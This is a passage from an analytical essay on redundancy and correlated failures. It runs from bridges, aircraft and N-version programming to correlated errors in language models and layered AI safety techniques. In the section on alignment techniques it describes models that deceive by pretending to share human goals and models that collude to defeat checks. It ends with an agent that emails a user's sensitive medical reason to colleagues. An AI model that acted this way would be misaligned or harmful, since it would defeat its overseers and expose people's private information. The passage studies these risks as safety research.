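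The cheapest design changes in the same way. In one set of calculations, Beck gave the bars very different material strengths. With a latent probability of 1 in 1,000 and no jerk when a bar failed, the cheapest design had only one bar. At 1 in 100 it had two, and its material cost about 44 per cent more. Beck concludes that structures should be redundant because of gross errors, even if raising safety factors to guard against them is not worthwhile. That fits Champlain Towers South, whose design errors were too large for any reasonable safety factor to cover.

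The conclusion depends heavily on the elements failing independently. A second truss might not have saved the Florida bridge. If FIGG had designed its joints with the same calculation, they would have had the same weakness. Both trusses failing this way would have been a common-cause failure, in which several elements fail from one shared cause.

Beck's figures for the two kinds of collapse are also assumptions, and it seems optimistic to assume that a collapse with warning costs one-fifth as much as one without. The Florida bridge gave 19 days of warning, and the jammed gate at Champlain Towers South gave roughly as much. In both cases people noticed that something was wrong, but nobody moved those in danger. Warning saves lives only if someone understands it and has the authority to act. The NTSB recommended that Florida's agreements with the local bodies that build bridges require those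 responsible to close the bridge and the road beneath it, and to support the bridge's full weight, as soon as structural cracks appear during construction.

### The lifeboat argument

Beck's method needs a figure for the latent failure probability. Hansson considers what to do when a backup would be a waste of money according to the available figure, but that figure may be wrong.

The Titanic's hull had sixteen watertight compartments, and the ship could float with four of them flooded. People believed it was unsinkable, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. When it sank in 1912, about 1,500 people died. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder today with a convincing plan for a ship that really is unsinkable. Analysts calculate that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life they could be expected to save, and that the money would save far more people elsewhere. Hansson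 thinks a good engineer should include the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and the result could then be disastrous.

A small doubt about a safety analysis can greatly change the estimated cost of saving a life. Suppose, using invented figures, that the lifeboats cost $10 million and would save 1,000 people if the ship sank, and that the analysts put the chance of its ever sinking at 1 in 100,000. The expected number of lives saved is 0.01, at a cost of $1 billion per life. But if there is a 1 in 100 chance that the analysts have made a serious mistake, and the ship would then have a 1 in 10 chance of sinking, the overall chance of sinking rises to about 1 in 1,000 and the cost per life falls to about $10 million.

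But the same doubt applies to the lifeboats. Their launching gear might jam, so perhaps the ship should carry a second set, and then a third in case the second jams too. Any calculation may be wrong, so this reason alone would justify endless backups. Hansson does not say where to stop. He accepts that the Swedish nuclear waste store would not need all its barriers by the usual standards of probabilistic risk assessment, but his argument would equally support adding another.

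Redundancy has a limit because each backup adds less safety than the one before it. A second set of lifeboats saves people only if the ship sinks and the first set fails. If the first set fails in 1 sinking out of 20, the second set costs about $200 million per life saved. On the same assumptions, a third set costs about $4 billion per life saved. Extra boats also add weight high above the water, which eventually makes the ship less stable.

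These probabilities are guesses of the kind Hansson distrusts, but a designer can instead ask how high the chance of sinking would have to be for a backup to be worth buying. For someone willing to spend $10 million to save a life, the first set is worth buying if the real chance is at least 1 in 1,000, which is plausible for a new kind of ship. The third set is worth buying only if the chance is at least 40 per cent, and the owner of a ship that dangerous should spend the money on a better hull instead.

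## Why backups fail together

Beck used the multiplication rule to estimate that two bars would both fail in 1 case in a million. The probability that two elements both fail is the probability that the first fails, multiplied by the probability that the second fails given that the first has. If the elements are independent, the first failure doesn't change the probability of the second. Two independent elements that each fail once in 1,000 uses therefore fail together once in a million uses, and three fail together once in a billion.

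Real elements often share causes of failure, such as a flood that reaches every pump in a basement. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading work on this problem, starting with a guideline from 1975. The simplest way to allow for shared causes is the beta factor, β, which is the fraction of an element's failures whose cause also disables the others.

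Suppose β is 10 per cent for two elements that each fail once in 1,000 uses. A shared cause then disables both once in 10,000 uses. They also fail together by coincidence less than once in a million uses (0.0009 × 0.0009), so the joint failure rate remains about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the rate for independent elements. A third element of the same kind adds almost no protection, because in this model the shared cause disables that one too. Even if β is only 1 per cent, the two elements fail together about 11 times as often as the multiplication rule predicts.

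### Proof without testing

The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that the safety-critical elements of an airliner fail no more than once in a billion hours of use. Running a single unit for that long would take about 114,000 years, and testing a thousand units at once would still take more than a century. Downer (2009) argues in *When Failure is an Option* that redundancy gave engineers and regulators a way around this problem.

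The idea of building a reliable system from unreliable parts goes back to a 1956 paper by the mathematician John von Neumann, who was trying to make computers work with thousands of faulty vacuum tubes. He proposed giving the same data to several identical machines and accepting the majority's answer. Engineers later realised that redundancy could help them demonstrate reliability as well as achieve it. A laboratory can find out within months whether a part fails about once in 1,000 hours. If three such parts fail independently, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is about one in a billion, and engineers can calculate this without testing the combination for a billion hours.

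But the engineers still need to know that the parts fail independently. They could run the parts together and count the joint failures, but at these failure rates that would take as long as the test they were trying to avoid. Butler and Finelli likewise conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently when the required reliability is this high. They also find the other arguments for independence too weak to make it an axiom.

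### Three ways to lose every backup

On 24 June 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into a cloud of volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean, and all four of its engines failed within minutes. A 747 can fly fairly safely on one engine. This one glided down out of the cloud, where the engines restarted, and the crew landed in Jakarta. According to Downer, the aviation industry had thought a quadruple engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. Nobody had considered ash, which stopped all four engines because they drew in the same air, even though they had no fault in common.

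The European rocket Ariane 5 carried two identical guidance computers on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, one as a backup for the other. Their software produced a number too large for the system to handle, and both computers shut down almost together. The rocket veered off course about 39 seconds into the flight and broke up. Neither computer had worn out or been damaged. The backup failed because it had the same design mistake as the main computer.

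Sometimes backups fail together because an earlier failure damages them all, as happened on United Airlines Flight 232 in July 1989. The DC-10's tail engine exploded, and shrapnel cut all three of the hydraulic systems the pilots needed to steer. The two wing engines still provided enough thrust to keep flying. Each hydraulic system had its own pumps and fluid, and the power sources were of different designs. The manufacturer had also tried to protect the aircraft against shrapnel, and the industry considered a triple hydraulic failure impossible. The crew regained some control by varying the power of the remaining engines and attempted a landing, which some of the passengers survived.

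Each of these mechanisms needs a different remedy. Moving the hydraulic lines further apart might have saved the DC-10's steering, but no amount of space between the 747's engines would have kept them all out of the ash. Differently written software might have saved Ariane 5, but the DC-10's hydraulics failed despite having differently designed power sources. Engineers can also make backups depend on different physical quantities, as when an aircraft measures its altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite. Downer warns that even this doesn't guarantee independence, since moisture or violent shaking can damage several kinds of instrument at once. Designers also tend to share an idea of what counts as a normal environment. If they all build engines to swallow birds of up to 4 pounds, a 20-pound swan will strain any of those engines.

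### When a spare engine adds danger

Downer uses an imaginary aircraft to show how redundancy can make a system less safe even if its elements fail independently. The aircraft can fly on one engine. Each engine has a 1 in 10 chance of failing during a flight, and one in ten of those failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft.

So on any flight each engine has a 0.01 chance of exploding and a 0.09 chance of merely stopping. With n engines, the chance that at least one explodes is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The chance that they all stop without an explosion is 0.09ⁿ. Either outcome is a catastrophe, so the total is

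1 − 0.99ⁿ + 0.09ⁿ

| Engines | At least one explodes | All stop, none explodes | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.81% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.07% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.007% | 3.9% |

The second engine is well worth having. Each engine after that reduces the risk of losing all power only slightly, but raises the risk of an explosion by nearly a percentage point.

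The safest number of engines depends on how often engines fail and how many of those failures are explosions. If an engine failed once in ten flights and one failure in 1,000 were an explosion, four engines would be about 20 times safer than two. But real engines fail far less often than that, and the more reliable they are, the less a spare adds to safety. If an engine failed once in 100,000 flights, with the same share of explosions, four engines would be about twice as dangerous as two. Boeing has argued, using its own probabilities, that its 777 is safer with two engines because there are fewer to fail catastrophically.

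Backups also make a system more complicated, a point central to the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents. When an airliner's engine fails, an electronic supervisor has to detect the failure, cut off the fuel, adjust the rudder and compensate for the lost thrust. The supervisor can also fail, and giving it a backup would require yet another device to choose between the two. Downer quotes a 1993 report to the FAA on some of these mechanisms: "they just have to work correctly".

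Parts with no physical connection can still fail together if the same people work on them. On one Lockheed L-1011, several engines failed because the same maintenance staff had worked on all three and left out the oil seals. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft across wide oceans must now have different people do the same job on each engine.

The calculation can also leave out human error. The FAA assesses the crew separately from the aircraft, so if a pilot decides which of two systems to trust, the manufacturer doesn't have to prove that the pilot will decide reliably. Downer points out that leaving the decision to the pilot can make the aircraft easier to certify without making it safer, and that courts and newspapers rarely hold the manufacturer responsible for a pilot's mistake.

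### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Software doesn't wear out, so running two copies of a program gives no protection against a mistake in it. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write programs from the same specification. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Its supporters assumed that separate programmers would make different mistakes. Some suggested that each program would need less testing because the vote would make up for its faults.

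*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program read radar data, checked 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 test cases. They then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated cases and compared the results with those of an extensively tested reference program.

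The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 7 in 10,000. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 test cases, including two cases where eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been only about 126 cases where more than one failed. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, and Knight and Leveson needed only 2.33 to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

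Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot that the angle between them could be either 0 or 180 degrees. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Programmers at both universities had faults in common, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others.

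Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. The researchers concluded that N-version programming might be less reliable than calculations that assumed independent failures had suggested, not that it was useless.

The sharpest criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students. They said the programmers had worked too casually, 200 acceptance cases were too few, and the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. They also said their own experiments had given different results. In one, six programs had 82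 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of faults was identical.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had counted identical faults, but a voting system fails when programs go wrong on the same input, which quite different faults can cause. They could find no sign that the UCLA team had tested for independence. A later group led by NASA tested for it, using programs developed by a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected it. On program quality, the UCLA experiments with published failure rates had much higher ones than Knight and Leveson's. The longer UCLA specification left less room for diversity because it told programmers which algorithms to use.

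The critics were right that a student exercise cannot settle how well professional teams would do, and a better process may well reduce shared faults. But aircraft already used the technique they were defending, so they needed evidence that a better process would reduce those faults, and the NASA result went against them.

The reply also reports a large improvement from N-version programming. Groups of three programs failed about 40 times in a million, compared with 700 for the average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been about 1 in a million. Someone who relied on the multiplication rule would have been right to use three programs but would have underestimated their failure rate by a factor of about 40.

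*Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) describes how interest in the method has revived because language models have made programs cheap to produce. The next section covers whether AI models make independent errors.

### Why separate programmers fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how programmers can work independently and still produce programs that fail together. Some inputs are harder than others. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programs that programmers might write which would fail on it. The probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a random input is the average of θ. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both their programs fail on a particular input is θ(x)², so their joint failure rate is the average of θ². This is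 always

(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the multiplication rule. The second measures how much difficulty varies between inputs and is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of the 0.25 expected if their results were independent.

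The effect is much larger when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. Suppose that 99 inputs in 100 are so easy that every program handles them, and that one program in ten fails on the hundredth. A single program then fails on 1 input in 1,000. Two programs fail together on 1 in 10,000, the same rate that a beta factor of 10 per cent would give, even though the programmers never communicated.

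In one example with assumed input difficulties, Eckhardt and Lee found that using five programs instead of one reduced the failure rate about a hundredfold. If the programs had failed independently, the reduction would have been more than 100,000-fold. To get below one failure in a billion, a designer would have needed 17 programs instead of five. If most programmers get a certain input wrong, adding programs to the vote even makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Eckhardt and Lee had little data on real programs and chose the difficulties for illustration, so their theory explains why failures coincide but doesn't predict how often.

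### More guards, less security?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that adding people as backups can backfire in three ways.

The first is common-mode error, in which one fault defeats several protections. With guards, the danger is an insider who helps the attackers. If 1 guard in 100 would help them, the chance of having at least one such insider is about 5 per cent with five guards and 18 per cent with 20.

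The second, social shirking, occurs when people take less care because they expect others to do the job. Norman (2004) suspects in *With safety and security, more can be less* that this contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which was apparently caused by switches installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews of the spacecraft. Norman thinks fewer reviewers would have been more likely to find the mistake, though one crash cannot show that.

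Sagan's third problem is overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take more risks. Norman's example is a machine with a second limit detector. Its operators go past the first limit because they trust the backup to stop them.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards affect each other's performance but objected that nobody had measured how strongly. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so six guards provide no security at all. Bunn changed one assumption: each additional guard multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. As guards were added, security rose well above the highest level in Sagan's model, then eventually declined but never collapsed. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rose to nearly 100 per cent and stayed there.

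Bunn considered the multiplying version more plausible, because many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't think six guards are useless. Larger numbers can also make each guard more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, but with more colleagues they might stay and fight. A larger force can also require two people to be present for critical tasks, so that an insider is never alone. A single traitor is a serious problem when five guards face three attackers, but probably not when 20 guards do.

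Bunn proposed collecting data from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already use to test their security. A later computer simulation in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, but a simulation cannot supply the missing measurements. Sagan said in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017) that the exchange made him and Bunn realise how little good empirical work existed on insiders, and led them to produce a book together.

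Bunn's objection to Sagan seems right. Sagan showed that adding guards could reduce security, but Bunn showed that whether it does depends on numbers neither of them had. Without those numbers, it is also hard to justify treating ten guards as ten independent barriers.

### Claiming independence without evidence

An engineer who multiplies two failure rates is claiming that nothing is likely to disable both elements at once. If that claim is wrong and β is 10 per cent, people who accepted a risk of 1 in a million are exposed to a risk of 1 in 10,000. They usually can't check the figure, and the manufacturer may save the cost of a better design or win approval more easily. Claiming independence without evidence therefore understates a risk that falls mostly on other people, whatever the engineer's intentions.

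These errors usually don't cancel out, because shared weather, designs and maintenance staff all make joint failures more likely, and the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula can't be negative. Two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs, which is better than independence, but a designer would need evidence for that too.

Engineers can be honest about independence without proving it. This answers the objection that nobody can prove independence at these levels, so demanding proof would ground every aircraft. Engineers can state the value of β they assumed and why, and show how the joint failure rate changes if the true value is higher. If they have no good reason to put β below 10 per cent, they should give the figure of 1 in 10,000 to whoever decides whether the risk is acceptable. Knight and Leveson ended their reply with a similar point, writing that relying on N-version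 programming for extreme reliability, where lives are at risk, raises "important ethical and moral questions".

Airliners have generally turned out to be about as safe as regulators predicted. Downer attributes this to the FAA's use of experience, rather than to the assumption being harmless. In practice the FAA relies much more on the records of earlier aircraft than on multiplied probabilities, and it requires new designs to resemble the old ones closely. Few other complex technologies have such a long record of service and accidents, so their regulators have to depend much more on the calculation.

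## Redundancy in AI systems

Two copies of a trained model, like two copies of any other program, tend to make the same mistake on the same input. *Homogeneous Redundancy*, a design guide from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, shows developers how to run identical AI components side by side and accept a result only when they agree. One of its examples is Tesla's driving computer, which has two AI chips. The second chip helps if the first one breaks, but not if both run the same model and the model is wrong. A shared software mistake also disabled both of Ariane 5's guidance computers. CSIRO lists extra cost and slower decisions as the drawbacks of this design, but not shared mistakes.

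Developers can instead combine elements that differ, such as a camera and a radar, models from different companies, or a model and a person. This helps only to the extent that the elements fail in different situations.

### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Cameras record light. Radar sends out radio waves and lidar laser pulses, and both measure distance from the reflections. Radio waves pass through fog and dust much better than visible light does. Lidar works in the dark, but thick fog scatters its pulses too.

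Waymo's driverless taxis use cameras, radar and lidar. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. Its driver-assistance system, which it calls Full Self-Driving (FSD), now relies on cameras alone, and the driver must supervise it.

*NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (2026), an AI-generated article from the Chinese motoring outlet 试驾备忘录, gives arguments for and against combining several kinds of sensor in a car. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that sensors which contradict each other confuse the system, and that this is more dangerous than relying on one kind. Tesla developed a high-resolution radar and fitted it to some cars, but dropped it on the grounds that it lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. Most large Chinese manufacturers combine several kinds of sensor and treat lidar as a safety backup. Lidar is now cheap enough to fit in cars costing about 100,000 yuan. An expert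 at a lidar company argued that dangerous road conditions, though rare across the industry, are a certainty for the driver who meets them.

Musk's objection describes a real problem. If the radar detects an obstacle and the camera doesn't, the car has to decide which to rely on, and a wrong decision could mean braking hard for no reason. But removing the radar doesn't make the camera right, and it removes the disagreement, which is at least a sign that one of the sensors is wrong. The car could respond to that sign by slowing down or alerting the driver. Musk has apparently accepted part of this argument. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, he wrote privately that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but insisted that no satisfactory radar was available.

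The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating how Tesla's FSD performs in poor visibility in October 2024. Its findings so far, in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), concern nine crashes that killed one person and injured another. Tesla had written software to detect when the cameras' view was impaired and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software either missed common conditions such as glare or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla concluded that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine.

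A car with only cameras has to use those same cameras to detect when their view is impaired. The warning system can therefore fail for the same reason as the driving system it monitors. The driver is the remaining backup, but low sun or fog can impair a person's view too. NHTSA wrote in a letter to Tesla of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), that the drivers may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they needed to intervene.

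In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes this as the last investigative step. In its July letter, NHTSA demanded test records and internal messages connected with a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". 快科技 gave the reply deadline as 12 August, and in early December 试驾备忘录 reported no outcome. NHTSA has not concluded that radar would have prevented the crashes. Nine crashes also cannot show which design is safer overall, because that would require comparing crash rates.

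### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Sensors can measure different physical quantities, but language models from different companies learn from overlapping collections of text, so they may pick up the same errors even if their developers never communicate. This matters because developers increasingly use one model to check another's work.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They compared every pair of models using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards.

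| | First leaderboard | Second leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 13% | 33% |
| Actual agreement | 42% | 60% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company, had the same underlying architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

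The chance figures assume that every wrong answer is equally likely to be chosen. Exam writers often include a wrong answer meant to mislead people, so some of the agreement probably comes from the questions, much as varying difficulty made programs fail together in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. The source of the agreement makes little difference to someone relying on a second model to catch the first one's errors. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, models less accurate than the marker scored too high because shared mistakes were marked correct.

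Shared judgements can also deny people a second chance. The same researchers simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were no doubt unsuited to the job, but an applicant whom one model ranked too low could not count on the next firm's model to rank them higher.

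Later studies have examined larger groups. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies to judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, for example whether one followed from the other or contradicted it. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

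9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

The majority vote of the nine-model panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 per cent of the time. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. Adding more models with the same average correlation, 0.391, could never make the panel equivalent to more than about 2.6 independent judges (1/0.391). Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9 per cent of the time. People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

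Maths problems leave much less room for interpretation. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) used them to test 67 models from 21 companies, including several of the strongest available in mid-2026. All 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 per cent. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3 per cent, so measuring every pair would still have led to an underestimate of how often the whole group fails. No method of choosing among these models' answers, including a vote, could achieve an error rate below 5.2 per cent on those 330 problems, because it cannot select a correct answer that no model has given. With only 17 failures observed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent.

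Choosing a checker from a different family of models may do little to prevent both models from making the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* by having pairs of models judge the same claims. In one version of the test, errors were less correlated across families (0.26) than within them (0.36), but both models accepted the same false claim almost as often across families (8.9 per cent) as within them (9.8 per cent). In another version, they did so slightly more often across families. Joint failures depend on how often each model is wrong as well as on the correlation, so a checker's lower accuracy can cancel out the benefit of choosing a more different model.

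Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger than 72, they share at least one mistake. The method misses the shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI in place of the students. They gave the original anti-missile specification to five coding tools running 23 models and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests. They then ran these 48 programs on a million random inputs. More than half never failed, but two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected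 if the programs failed independently.

The most common mistake was in checking whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them, for example when the points lie almost in a line. Programs in different languages, written by different tools, often failed on the same inputs.

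Voting still reduced the average number of failures in a million from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one very bad program caused more than half of all the single-program failures, and without it the average would have been about 173. The other two programs in a group could outvote it because they didn't share its faults. When two programs in a group shared the geometry mistake, they outvoted the third. About two-thirds of the groups never failed, and the rest averaged about 416 failures each.

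Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. They first discarded programs that failed a few basic tests. On average, a remaining program solved its problem completely 88 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for groups of five. This was less than half the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. Groups of five programs from the same model achieved only about a quarter of the expected improvement. The best pairing of two models reached 97 per cent, but the best single model reached 98 per cent.

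Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, but the two teams measured different things. Kim and colleagues counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, while Nogueira and colleagues counted how often two programs failed the same test. Better models could plausibly fail together less often but give the same wrong answer more often when they do. The tasks also differed, so neither result settles whether future models will make better backups for each other.

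### A person and an AI checking the same work

A model's mistakes may overlap less with a person's than with another model's. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, makes this case for laboratory safety. Other researchers had judged AI models unsafe for laboratory use because none identified more than 70 per cent of hazards. Radpour objects that a model that would be unsafe in charge of a laboratory might still be useful as a second check, since it doesn't get tired or distracted as people do.

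In one of Radpour's examples, a person misses 20 per cent of hazards and an AI misses 40 per cent. If they fail independently, the multiplication rule gives a joint miss rate of 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 per cent. If their failures have a correlation ρ, the joint rate for miss rates p and q is

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

With a correlation of 0.3, this comes to 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.196, or about 14 per cent. In the worst case, the AI misses everything that the person misses. Together they then miss 20 per cent, and the AI has added nothing. (The correlation in that case is only about 0.61, because two checkers with different miss rates can't fail on exactly the same hazards.)

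These figures assume that the person checks as carefully as before, but people may become less careful, as Sagan warned about guards. Radpour acknowledges this danger and cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that both experts and novices monitor automated systems less well when other tasks compete for their attention. Radpour's figures are projections that don't include this effect.

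The benefit can disappear if the person becomes less careful. Working alone, the person originally missed 20 per cent of hazards. If the person's miss rate rises to 50 per cent and the failures are independent, the pair also misses 20 per cent. If the failures have a correlation of 0.3, a rise to about 33 per cent has the same effect. If the person stops looking and accepts the AI's verdict, the pair misses 40 per cent of hazards, twice as many as the person originally missed alone.

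People don't always become careless when they work with an AI. Radpour cites medical research in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 per cent. The AI's effect on people's work has to be measured in each workplace, with people who know the AI is there, because testing the person and the AI separately and multiplying their error rates would miss it.

Radpour treats the AI's false alarms as a minor inconvenience compared with a missed hazard. That may be true of one false alarm, but someone who has dismissed 50 may well dismiss the next warning without reading it.

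### Layers of safety techniques

AI developers often describe their safety work as defence in depth, a series of barriers like the one planned for Sweden's nuclear waste. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, report that OpenAI lists it as a core principle and that Google DeepMind invokes it for preventing misuse. They show its appeal with ten techniques that each fail 1 time in 10. If the techniques fail independently, all ten fail together once in 10 billion times. If they all fail under the same conditions, the rate stays at 1 in 10. Even a shared cause behind only 1 per cent of each technique's failures would undo most of the gain, because all ten would then fail together about once in 1,000 times.

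Yang (2026) tested checks on AI agents' actions in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* and found that two AI checks were worth about 1.2 to 1.4 independent checks, while a fixed set of rules plus one AI check was worth about 1.9 to 2.1.

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model does some or all of the rating, guided by written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model in the hope that it will outperform the supervisor. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such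 as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. In iterated amplification, a person divides hard tasks into parts that weaker AIs can do, and developers train a stronger AI on the combined results. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but not pursue goals of its own.

They then considered seven conditions that might defeat these techniques:

- Cost: the technique is so expensive, or weakens the model so much, that developers skip it.
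- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- Deception: models learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals.
- Collusion: models cooperate to defeat the check.
- Spillover: training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- Judging: evaluating an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Generalisation: a model that behaves well in safety training behaves dangerously in new situations.

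"Yes" in the table means that the condition could defeat the technique. "Unclear" includes three cases where the paper's own table and discussion disagree.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spillover | Judging | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
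| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | Unclear | Unclear | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have almost identical rows in the table. All three fit the way companies already train models, which makes them cheap but also gives them many of the same weaknesses. A company that combined them would have three layers of protection, but a single deceptive model might defeat them all. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these techniques alone carries high risk.

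They see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering. Debate might expose a deceptive model that representation engineering might miss, and representation engineering covers most of debate's weaknesses. Both are still vulnerable to dangerous generalisation, as is every other technique in the table except Scientist AI.

Cost differs from the other conditions because a cheap technique doesn't make an expensive one affordable, whereas a technique that resists deception can protect a model when the other fails. If debate is too expensive and developers leave it out, representation engineering has to work alone, and deception could defeat it.

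Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and most of its entries are judgements rather than test results. They rate debate as safe against deception largely because mathematical proofs show that honest arguments can win under idealised conditions, although nobody had yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model. A "Yes" means only that the chance of failure is not negligible, so two techniques with the same entry might still fail on different occasions. The comparison also leaves out monitoring and safety testing, which developers can add as further layers with possibly different weaknesses.

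The table therefore can't provide a joint failure rate. To measure one, researchers would have to apply the techniques together and count how often they all fail. They can do this for minor misbehaviour, which is common enough to count, but the catastrophes that most concern Dung and Mai have not happened. A technique's record on minor misbehaviour may be a poor guide to how well it would prevent a catastrophe.

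## Accidents in which no part fails

A backup protects people when something breaks, but some accidents happen even though every part works. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. An AI agent resolves calendar clashes using three tools that list events, change events and send email. Its user adds an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues about the change, revealing the reason.

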